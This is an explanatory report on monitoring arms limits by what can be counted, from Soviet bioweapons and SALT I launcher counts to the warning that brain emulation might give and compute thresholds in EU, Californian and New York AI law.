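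Much of that work went on inside Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made civilian drugs and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Foreign governments learned the programme's true scale mainly from scientists who defected, starting in 1989. They could not have learned as much by counting fermenters, because a large pharmaceutical industry also needs them.

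The treaty lacked inspections only partly because of technical difficulty. Negotiators deliberately left verification out because the Soviet Union would not accept inspectors on its territory. The United States had already decided to give up its own biological weapons, which it thought had little military value, and it assumed the Soviets would see little to gain from cheating. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that the United States might never have accepted the treaty if it had understood Soviet intentions better. Negotiators later tried to add inspections, but the effort collapsed in the early 2000s. Biotechnology companies had strongly opposed it to protect their trade secrets, and Daley notes that governments also disagreed about defensive research and export controls.

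A comparison with chemical weapons shows how much these other causes matter. Chemical plants are hard to tell apart too. The nerve agent sarin and the industrial compound ethylene glycol are both clear, colourless, odourless liquids. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 includes intrusive inspections. According to Vaynman and Volpe, governments could persuade chemical companies to accept inspectors because the companies were used to regulation and had fewer secrets left to protect.

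That explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. Both technologies have few military uses and many civilian ones, and the theory allows either factor to dominate. It is therefore consistent with strict inspections in one case and none in the other.

### Limiting launchers and leaving warheads free

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed for the first time to limit their long-range nuclear missiles. The agreement was part of SALT I, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that produced it. It froze the number of launchers, meaning the silos and submarine tubes that hold the missiles, but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry.

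Satellites could photograph silos and submarines, so each side could count the other's launchers without sending inspectors. Lowenthal (1982), in *The START Proposal*, a report for the US Congress, attributes the choice to count launchers partly to what the two countries could monitor. Once a missile is in its silo, nobody can be sure how many warheads it has without physically inspecting it. Both governments also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately conceal their weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*.

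Meanwhile, American engineers had developed a missile that could release several warheads and send each to a different target. These multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) let a country multiply its warheads without building new launchers.

When the two sides signed, the United States had 1,054 launchers on land and 656 on submarines. FAS gives 1,618 Soviet launchers on land, built or under construction, while Kieninger gives 1,607. The table shows these figures alongside Lowenthal's later ones. The table's 1972 warhead figures come from a letter Kieninger found, in which White House official Alexander Haig defended the agreement to Ronald Reagan.

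| | 1972 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet launchers on land | 1,618 | 1,398 (1979) |
| Soviet launchers on submarines | 740 | 950 (1979) |
| Soviet launchers in total | 2,358 | 2,348 (1979) |
| Soviet warheads | about 3,700 | about 7,500 (1982) |
| American warheads | about 5,900 | about 7,500 (1982) |

The agreement let the Soviets exchange older launchers for new ones on submarines, and their total number of launchers barely changed. The number of warheads roughly doubled, from about 1.6 to about 3.2 per launcher. The two sets of warhead figures may not cover exactly the same weapons, but the number clearly increased. The Soviets began to deploy MIRVs in 1974 and added about 500 warheads a year to their land-based missiles.

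Governments couldn't count the warheads inside a silo, but Kieninger shows that they could still have monitored a limit on MIRVs. A missile has to fly before anyone can trust it, and the other side could watch those flights with satellites and radar, so a ban on MIRV flight tests would have needed no inspectors. Lowenthal reports that Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, later told the Senate that a weapon system needs 20 to 30 tests before it is reliable. By June 1969 the United States had tested MIRVs on its land-based missiles seven times and had scheduled 21 more tests for the next twelve months.

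The number of flight tests was therefore a good progress metric. Outsiders could observe it, they knew roughly what level was dangerous, and in the summer of 1969 it gave about a year's warning. Gerard Smith, who led the American negotiators, proposed that both countries stop where they were. His agency predicted that by 1978 the Soviets could have missiles with eight warheads each, so 400 of their largest missiles could carry 3,200 warheads. Smith warned that if an agreement left some weapons unrestricted, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels".

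President Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger wanted the new warheads, which they hoped would restore American superiority. Congress was pressing for a ban, so in April 1970 Nixon and Kissinger proposed one that they expected the Soviets to reject. It banned testing and deployment but not production, and required inspections on Soviet territory. The Soviets replied with a proposal to ban production and deployment but allow testing, with no inspections. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that inspections were necessary, but Kissinger's scientific advisers thought American intelligence could monitor a ban without them.

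The United States completed its tests that summer, and a ban on flight tests lost its appeal to the Soviets, who had not begun their own. Nobody knows whether the Soviets would have accepted Smith's full proposal, because Nixon forbade him to make it. By March 1973 Kissinger was warning a colleague that unlimited Soviet MIRVs would create "an unbelievable strategic problem".

### When the uncounted quantity can grow

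SALT I is a standard example of a general problem with monitoring weapons by what can be counted. It limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each, so a country could still increase its total number of warheads. Similarly, in Iraq, inspectors counted declared uranium while the government enriched undeclared uranium. After the First World War, Allied inspectors in Germany tried to distinguish machines for making weapons from machines for general use, and one German company made artillery under cover of railway work.

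MIRVs came before the launcher limit. President Lyndon Johnson authorised the American programme in 1965, partly as an answer to Soviet missile defences, and the United States had stopped adding launchers by 1968. The Soviets would probably have wanted MIRVs even without a treaty. But the limit made warheads per missile one of the main ways left to expand, and Kieninger concludes that the agreement spurred the arms race. It is hard to say how much of the later growth the agreement caused.

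Negotiators learned from the experience, and in SALT II they agreed to count every missile of a given type as if it carried the largest number of warheads that type had ever released in a test. This replaced a number nobody could see with one both sides had observed, but it could overstate how many warheads a country had deployed. The United States had tested its Minuteman III missile with seven warheads and said it deployed only three. Its 550 missiles therefore carried 1,650 warheads but would count as 3,850 under a strict version of the rule. Lowenthal pointed out that a country counted as having seven warheads on each missile has a reason to install all seven.

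The nuclear audit is a more reliable measure than the launcher count because governments have less room to substitute something else for what is counted. A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and estimates of the minimum amount differ by a factor of about two. A single launcher could hold a missile with one warhead or, for the largest Soviet type, ten. A count is most useful when the thing counted is indispensable and governments can't get much more out of each unit of it.

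All of this evidence comes from a few cases that later writers selected, often because something had gone wrong. Historians write less about limits that worked without incident, so these cases can't show how often monitoring fails. The governments' motives also differed between cases. Both superpowers wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, which made inspections easier to impose, while in 1970 the White House was trying to protect a weapon of its own.

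Even the standard for adequate checking was partly political. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Some inspections seemed necessary because instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. But each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, and Daley notes that neither came from a technical calculation. The treaty the two governments signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the hardest to check.

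## Would whole brain emulation give more warning than other routes to machine intelligence?

A government monitoring brain emulation could track the number of microscopes, computers and mapped neurons, but not how much researchers still had to learn about how neurons work. Emulation would give a long warning if computing power were the last requirement to be met. It might give almost none if the understanding of neurons came last, which now looks more likely.

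*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. If a friend asked the model about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either recall the memory or report that it had none.

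### What an emulation needs

To scan a brain, researchers preserve it, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections. This work is easy to measure. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per neuron, in 2025 dollars, fell from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae.

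A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so mapping one at $100 per neuron would cost $8.6 trillion. To map it for less than a billion dollars, the cost per neuron would have to fall to about a cent. Between the worm in 1986 and the zebrafish in 2025, the cost fell by about 12 per cent a year, and at that rate it would take about 70 years to reach a cent. But this estimate is unreliable because it rests on two points from different animals, and recent progress has been faster. In a trial published in 2018, reconstructing a fruit fly neuron took 11.2 hours of human work. A few years later, with better software, proofreading took 19 minutes per neuron.

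A connectome shows how neurons are connected, but not how they behave. Researchers also need rules for how each neuron responds to its inputs, which takes milliseconds, and for how its connections strengthen, weaken, form and disappear, which takes minutes to weeks. To learn these rules, they record living neurons, or stimulate one and watch how others react. The obvious metric is the share of an animal's neurons that they can record at once, which is about 80 per cent in zebrafish larvae, 50 per cent in the worm and 1 per cent in mice. In a mouse, light scatters too much for microscopes to see single cells more than about 1.5 mm deep, so Zanichelli and colleagues expect that researchers will have to infer most of what mammalian neurons do from their structure. Nobody yet knows how to do that reliably, and no metric shows how far away a solution is.

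Hardware is the easiest ingredient to track. With simple neuron models, emulating a mouse brain takes roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second and one to two terabytes of memory. A single current chip is fast enough but has less than a third of a terabyte of memory. Scaled by neuron count, a human brain needs about 1,200 times as much computing power and memory as a mouse brain. The amount of hardware at which emulation becomes dangerous is still uncertain, because nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs. According to the 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a model that represents the separate branches of each neuron would take about 100 times more computing power than one that treats each neuron as a point.

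### Why small animals should come first

The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, a fruit fly 140,000, a mouse 70 million and a person 86 billion. Each has roughly 500 to 1,200 times as many neurons as the one before, so they form a natural series of milestones. If a method works on a mouse, much of the remaining work is scaling it up, and outsiders can follow that kind of engineering.

People can also test an emulated animal against a real one, which a commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* considers a major advantage over other routes. Ordinary scientists could test whether an emulated mouse behaves like a real one, whereas nobody has an equally simple way to check whether AI safety work is succeeding.

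Scanning a large brain would be hard to hide. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that imaging a whole mouse brain in five years would take about 40 to 50 advanced electron microscopes running in parallel. The 2026 memo considers a cheaper method, which swells the tissue so that its fine structure is visible under ordinary light, and estimates that scanning a human brain this way in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers. Like a uranium enrichment plant, a site that large would be easier to detect than a programmer working on a laptop, but inspectors would see it only once somebody was ready to scan a person.

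### The latest of three dates

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, worked out what these ingredients imply for timing. A Monte Carlo model runs the same calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs, to show how uncertainty in the inputs affects the result. Each run of Sandberg's model has six steps:

1. Choose how much biological detail an emulation needs, centred on the detailed electrical behaviour of neurons, and calculate the computing power this requires.
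2. Choose a budget for computing between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve to a random resample of historical data on computing power per dollar. The hardware date is the year when the budget can buy the required power.
4. Choose a year within the next 30 when serious work on scanning whole brains begins. Add a delay of about ten years, with a standard deviation of ten, to get the scanning date.
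5. Add a separate and much more uncertain delay, with a standard deviation of 30 years, to the same starting year. This gives the neuroscience date, when people can turn a scan into a working model.
6. Take the latest of the three dates as the arrival of emulation.

Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios, and an appendix gives the results for a different set of historical hardware data. The table's arrival dates cover only the scenarios in which emulation arrives.

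| | Main hardware data | Other hardware data |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware comes last | 56% | 32% |
| Neuroscience comes last | 35% | 51% |
| Scanning comes last | 8% | 17% |
| Median arrival | 2064 | 2059 |
| Middle half of arrivals | 2053–2080 | 2047–2074 |
| Computing never becomes powerful enough | 20% | 51% |

The median moves by only five years, but the most common bottleneck changes from hardware to neuroscience. The bottleneck matters more than the median for predicting warning. Sandberg says these shares depend heavily on the model, and that many of its inputs are his own guesses. He is least confident about neuroscience, because researchers can't tell which past projects it resembles until they have solved much of the problem.

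An example shows why the bottleneck matters. Suppose that the price of computing halves every two years, that the cost of emulating a brain is proportional to its number of neurons, and that the same scanning methods and neuroscience work for mice and humans. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain, so the price of computing must halve just over ten times before a budget that can run a mouse emulation can run a human one. That would take about 20 years.

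| | Hardware last | Neuroscience last |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning ready | 2045 | 2045 |
| Neuroscience ready | 2050 | 2065 |
| Hardware ready for a human brain | 2065 | 2050 |
| First mouse emulation | 2050 | 2065 |
| First human emulation | 2065 | 2065 |
| Warning from the mouse | 15 years | none |
| Human emulations the budget can run in 2065 | 1 | about 180 |

Human emulation could arrive in the same year whether hardware or neuroscience is the last requirement met, but the warning would differ. If hardware comes last, people can watch a working mouse emulation for 15 years and follow the price of computing towards a fairly clear target. If neuroscience comes last, the same discovery makes both mouse and human emulation possible. By then computing has been getting cheaper for another 15 years, which leaves a hardware overhang, or enough available computing power to scale up a new method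 as soon as people find it. Sandberg notes that such a breakthrough could come long after society had decided the field was going nowhere and stopped watching.

The contrast would be less stark in practice, because researchers would presumably test a new theory on mice before they scanned a person. But the warning would last only as long as the tests, perhaps months or a few years.

Sandberg measures the overhang by how many human emulations a million dollars can run when emulation first becomes possible. If hardware is the last piece to be ready, a million dollars runs between a thousandth of an emulation and one. If something else is last, the most typical scenarios allow up to a thousand, and some allow billions, though he questions how seriously to take those. In his main run, scenarios limited by neuroscience or scanning also tend to come earlier than those limited by hardware. So if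 emulation comes surprisingly soon, it will probably come with little warning and in many copies.

Even the 15-year warning depends on nobody spending more. In the hardware-last column, somebody who multiplied the budget by 180 after seeing the mouse emulation could run a human emulation in 2050. An increase of that size is well within the thousandfold range of budgets in Sandberg's model, and an emulated mouse might persuade a government to pay for it. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that success with a mouse would trigger massive investment in human emulation.

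Evidence since 2014 has made it more likely that neuroscience is the bottleneck. Zanichelli and colleagues report that one graphics chip can now simulate an insect-sized nervous system, and that researchers have used large clusters to run simulations of very simple neurons at close to the size of the human brain. They call a shortage of data a more fundamental limitation than hardware. If a faithful emulation needs far more detail, hardware could still be the last requirement to be met, but finding out how much detail it needs is itself a problem for neuroscience.

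### Forty years with the worm's wiring

The roundworm C. elegans is the best test of whether these metrics track progress towards emulation. In 1986, after 15 years of work, biologists published the wiring of its nervous system. The share of the wiring that had been mapped reached nearly 100 per cent that year, but forty years later nobody has a faithful emulation of the worm.

One of the best current models, BAAIWorm (2024), includes 136 of the worm's 300 neurons and a simulated body with 96 muscles. It reproduces the zigzag path that a worm follows towards an attractive chemical, but it does not learn. Another group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms without modelling the biology. The networks could predict the worms' brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that extending this to about two minutes would require recordings from about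 8,400 worms.

The worm's wiring diagram left out much of what an emulation needs. The 1986 map combined data from several animals, and later studies found that 40 to 50 per cent of the connections between neurons can differ from one worm to another. When researchers stimulated individual neurons and measured the effect on others, across 23,433 pairs, the signals often did not follow the paths expected from the wiring. Neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals outside their connections, and no current model of the worm includes the neuropeptides that carry many of these messages.

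Emulation may still be possible. Scientists could not switch individual worm neurons on and off with light until 2005, and they still can't record the whole nervous system at once. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. With more money and today's tools, emulating the worm might take years rather than decades. But the wiring map was a poor measure of progress, because it tracked the ingredient that happened to come first.

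The fruit fly gives more encouraging results. In 2024 researchers published a full connectome of an adult female's brain, and a team that included Philip Shiu, who also co-wrote the report, turned it into a working model of more than 127,000 neurons. They tuned only one number, the overall strength of the connections. In tests focused on feeding and grooming, the model got 91 per cent of 164 experimental predictions right. This is good evidence that wiring can reveal a lot about some circuits. However, the simulated neurons are silent until stimulated, while a real fly's brain is always active, and the model cannot learn.

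In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to groom itself and ate. According to Carboncopies, a group that promotes brain emulation, the company's chief executive seemed to confirm on social media that it had uploaded a fruit fly, and the posts drew millions of views. The company's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The team connected Shiu's brain model to an existing simulated body. A handful of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from brain to body, set simple controls such as speed and direction. The team chose many of these mappings by hand. Separate software, which the team had trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs.

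About two weeks later, a team under the biologist Bing Wen Brunton attached a model of the worm's wiring to a virtual fly body and trained the combination to walk. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes other scientists who think that even a random network might learn to walk this way, since so much of the behavior comes from the training. Shiu, who is now head of engineering at Eon, agreed that the virtual fly was not a full copy. The episode was a false alarm on the most intuitive measure of capability, which is whether the simulation behaves like the animal.

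A better metric would test whether an emulation and the animal respond alike to the same intervention, such as silencing a particular neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues want such tests and say the field has no standard ones. They scored existing models from 0 to 3 on each of ten dimensions, and no model scored highly on all of them. They also point to the zebrafish larva as a promising test case. Researchers have recorded about 70,000 neurons in one fish for two hours, and in late 2025 they expected to have the same fish's wiring within about a year. That would let them compare structure and activity in a single vertebrate.

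The largest detailed map of mouse brain tissue covers one cubic millimetre of the visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain. It contains around 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections, but by January 2025 people had proofread only about 1,700 of the long fibres that carry neurons' signals. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, and a comprehensive mouse programme would cost between $100 million and a few billion dollars. Outsiders can follow all of these figures, but the figures mainly describe scanning, which was least often the bottleneck in Sandberg's model.

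### What half an emulation is good for

The warning would be worth less if work on emulation led to neuromorphic (brain-like) AI first, as Bostrom expected. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk about artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities), Salamon and Shulman say they think hardware is difficult to influence and neuroscience is the most likely bottleneck, so a funder who wanted emulation sooner could pay for more neuroscience. On Sandberg's model, this funding should also lengthen the warning, because it makes hardware more likely to be the last requirement met. But emulation and neuromorphic AI are hard to separate because better hardware, brain imaging and neuroscience speed up both, and Salamon and Shulman do not know which would gain more.

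*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that the research would benefit AI first, because some parts of the brain are much harder to study than others and researchers will have usable pieces long before they have a whole. AI developers can take a piece, fill in what is missing with machine learning, and train the result to be capable. Only an emulation project needs the result to resemble a person, because its claim to safety depends on copying human values along with human intelligence. The post concludes that solving between 5 and 95 per cent of the problem would do harm, and that most projects would stop in that range.

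If this is right, the milestones that make emulation attractive are also dangerous. A working mouse emulation would show that human emulation was getting closer, but somebody else could copy its simulated cortex, enlarge it and train it as an AI. The post offers little historical evidence for this. Its author thinks AI has taken few ideas from neuroscience so far because neuroscience has discovered so little about the brain's algorithms. There is at least some demand for such discoveries. The post mentions Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, where one neuroscientist hopes to find the brain's core algorithm. One commenter doubts that a detailed copy would reveal much, since AI developers can already inspect every number inside their own models yet still have no theory of intelligence.

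The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees with the post about projects that aim at full emulation, but he defends mapping the wiring alone. In his view, the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, and thousands of studies have already examined it in small samples. A map of the whole brain would add little to those studies, because it records what an animal has learned rather than how it learns. It could reveal much more about the regions that produce innate drives such as loneliness or compassion. These regions contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and scientists characterise about ten a year, so the work would take centuries at that pace. A wiring map could show which groups to study first. Byrnes hopes this would help people design AI with something like human kindness.

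The post's author finds this somewhat plausible, but worries that a published connectome would make partial emulations easier to build. The disagreement is largely about whether the missing knowledge about the cortex is in the wiring. The worm's history gives Byrnes some support, since researchers have had a full map of its small nervous system for 40 years and still don't know how it works. His proposal would also fund the most measurable part of emulation research, but it is a different strategy, because he wants the map for what it could teach about human motives and does not expect it to lead to a working copy of a person.

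### A second transition

Even if emulation came first and went well, people would still have to deal with AI. Salamon and Shulman describe emulation as an unstable state, because if human researchers can design advanced AI, emulated researchers can do it faster. A society that had used its warning to prepare for emulations might then have very little warning of the AI that emulated researchers built.

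Salamon and Shulman still think emulation would probably help. If one project were four years ahead of its rivals and its emulations ran a thousand times faster than people, it would have 4,000 years of thinking time to make AI safe. *Superintelligence 27* summarises Bostrom's view that AI might also come as less of a shock to a world that already contained many fast minds, and that those minds might find AI easier to control.

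These benefits are hard to combine with a long warning. Emulations can run a thousand times faster than humans only if there is a lot of spare computing power when they arrive, which happens when hardware is not the last requirement to be met. If hardware comes last, people get years of warning, but the first emulation runs at about human speed, so a four-year lead provides only about four years of thinking time.

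If emulation comes first, the later transition to AI also adds its own risk. Suppose, for illustration, that going straight to AI carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe and the transition to emulation carries 5 per cent. The emulations would then have to cut the risk from AI to below about 15.8 per cent for the emulation route to be safer, since 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158 is about 0.20. Bostrom thought that emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but he found the overall effect unclear once he included the second. He saw a better case for promoting emulation if one is pessimistic about people's ability to control AI, or expects the two technologies to arrive at about the same time.

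### Would emulation arrive in time?

Artificial general intelligence will probably arrive before whole brain emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* quotes an estimate by Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report. If somebody first succeeds with an animal that has fewer than a million neurons, he estimates that a convincing mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion and come in the 2030s, and that the first human emulation would cost tens of billions and come by the late 2040s. Schons adds that the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the dates could slip by ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 for the human. The memo puts artificial general intelligence within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. Even the emulation Schons describes might be a generic brain that cannot learn.

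The memo also considers what would happen if advanced AI took over the research. Software could do the proofreading and much of the theory, but cells would still need time to grow and tissue would still need slicing. The memo estimates 3 to 12 months to work out the rules for neurons, 2 to 4 to test them on mice, and 2 to 4 to scan a person, a total of 7 to 20 months. Each emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run, far more than a human expert or an AI system. The author worked out these rough figures with a lot of help from an AI model, but the order of events does not depend on their precision.

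On this timetable, emulation can't serve as the slower, more visible route to machine intelligence, because AI gets there first. Emulation would also become much less predictable. If AI compressed decades of work in the field into months, the trend in the cost of mapping neurons would be of little use for forecasting, and the main remaining signal would be the construction of a very large scanning facility.

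The strategy makes more sense if governments halt the development of advanced AI for decades. The commenter who praised emulation for its visible progress argues that until such a ban, AI companies will advance with or without ideas from neuroscience, so the spillover from emulation research hardly matters. After a ban, the commenter argues, emulation would be the safest thing to fund. The post's author replies that emulation research is research into general intelligence, and could supply the algorithms that the ban was meant to block. A government that banned AI but exempted emulation would therefore have to monitor neuroscience laboratories as well as data centres, and would have much less to count in the laboratories.

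## Why do AI rules count computing power, and who can check the count?

The AI systems that will probably arrive before emulation are also large physical projects. Developers train them on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that satellites can photograph. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have therefore tied legal duties to the size of the project. If training a model takes more than a set number of operations, its developer has to do more to show that the model is safe. Developers count the operations themselves. Outsiders can estimate fairly well how many chips a site holds, but can find out much less about what the chips are doing.

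### The case for a compute threshold

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) compares the main inputs to AI: data, algorithms and computing power, or compute. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects, so a government can detect large collections of them, count them and keep them from particular buyers. They also have few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print their finest features.

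*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the narrower case for putting a number into law. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, though better methods are gradually weakening that link. A developer has to plan and pay for a training run in advance, so it can estimate the compute before training starts, when there is no trained model to test. It could avoid the rule by using less compute, but with the same methods it would usually get a weaker model. The threshold also spares small companies, because compute is expensive.

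Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for a model's capability and a cruder one for its risk, and they propose using it only as a first filter. A developer whose model crosses the threshold would notify the regulator and test the model, and the safeguards required would depend on the results. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money on tests. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because nobody is required to examine a model below the threshold.

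### How to count the operations

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a token is a piece of text about as long as a short word. To make a prediction from each token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. This gives a simple formula for training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP):

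training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the result is 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 3.6 times the European threshold of 10²⁵, but 36 per cent of the 10²⁶ threshold that California and New York use.

Many models use only some of their parameters on each token, and the formula should include only those. If the example model used a tenth of its parameters at a time, its training would take 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and fall below all of these thresholds. The formula leaves out later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and developers reward the attempts that work.

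Leading developers often keep the numbers of parameters and tokens secret. The other way to count is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, an older chip that can do 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data. If they reach 40 per cent of full speed, training the example model would take 25,000 of these chips about 19 weeks.

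Small errors in the count matter less because the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 30 per cent error amounts to roughly ten weeks of growth.

### What the thresholds trigger

The table gives the main rules as they stand in December 2026.

| Rule | Threshold | Status | What crossing it triggers | Would it cover the example model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
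| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | In force, with full enforcement powers since August 2026 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 | Publish a short report on each model; companies with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework | No |
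| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a short report and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours; companies with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework | No |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ | Revoked in January 2025 | Notify the government of planned or ongoing training, describe security measures, share safety test results | No |

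EU law presumes that a model above the threshold poses "systemic risk", though the developer can try to rebut this. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the same category. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists the dangers that developers of the most advanced models must address, including cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add two compute thresholds. A model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP that can generate text, speech, images or video generally counts as general-purpose, which carries lighter duties. A company that modifies somebody else's model generally becomes responsible for it as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute.

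The American state laws require less and depend more on revenue than on compute. New York's legislature originally used compute to decide which developers were large enough for the heaviest duties. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a later amendment replaced that test with the $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. A California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" aimed at developers that have both the compute and the revenue. Illinois has passed a similar law, which Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) says will start in 2027.

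A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train one of the world's largest models and be required to tell the public very little. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists seven things that every developer above the threshold must publish about a new model. They include its release date, the languages it supports and its intended uses, but not the amount of compute used to train it, so readers may not learn that figure even though it determines who has to publish.

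California's lawmakers also acknowledged that the threshold could miss dangerous models. The law's text, in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that new legislation may be needed if they do.

### What belongs in the total?

Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only the main training run. They pointed out that the evidence linking compute to performance came from such runs, and that later fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to the total, or 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of. Other companies also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so including fine-tuning would mean updating the count each time.

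Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that SB 53 counts the computing power used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* has the same rule. The preamble to the EU AI Act suggests also counting the computing power used to generate synthetic training data.

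The lawmakers' choice looks better now than it did in 2024, because developers have since begun to use much more computing power for reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler themselves cited estimates that changes made after the main run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. But a broad definition makes the total harder to check, because a year of smaller runs spread over several sites is harder to trace than one long run on one large cluster.

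### How many models are above the line?

*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model above the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. It projects about 10 such models by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These forecasts date from May 2025, and the range for 2027 runs from about 10 to 80 models, depending on how much developers invest and how many of them compete to build the leading models.

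The projection covers only notable models that developers have announced, and it counts a model and its later fine-tuned versions as one. A regulator that treated each version separately would have many more models to deal with.

The number of models above the threshold rises so quickly because the threshold is fixed while training runs grow. In Epoch AI's central projection, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a model that was at the frontier when it crossed the threshold would have used only about 1 per cent as much compute as the largest new model three years later. Regulators could raise the threshold to keep the list short, but better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same compute, which is a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler describe both considerations and do not think it obvious which should outweigh the other.

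### Who checks the developer's figure?

European regulators now have strong powers on paper. The Commission's AI Office can demand technical documents, obtain access to a model and order changes, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Office can also restrict a model's availability and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff shortly before these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

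Documents can reveal a mistake in the arithmetic, but they are less useful for catching a developer that leaves out a whole training run. For that, a regulator needs evidence that the developer did not write, and the best public source is the data centres.

### Estimating a data centre from outside

Epoch AI publishes estimates of the computing capacity of large AI data centres around the world, based mostly on public documents and commercial satellite images. The sites include the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI and Oracle use.

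The researchers begin with free, low-resolution satellite pictures, which are frequent enough to show when builders cleared the land, put up walls and finished the roofs. They then buy sharper images and look for cooling equipment. AI chips produce so much heat that most of the cooling has to sit outside the building, and this helps to distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. At Abilene, the images show rows of rectangular chillers with 24 fans each. Epoch AI has specifications for hundreds of cooling products, and from these it has worked out how much heat a unit of a given type and size can remove. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the researchers can work backwards:

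power for computing = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lights and power supplies.

Permits provide a separate check. Data centres usually have diesel generators in case the grid fails, and American developers normally need an air quality permit to install them. The permit application gives the number and size of the generators, and sometimes includes blueprints. At Abilene, Epoch AI could also use the gas turbines, the substations and a report by Crusoe, which built the site. It found six estimates of the power each building can draw, from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

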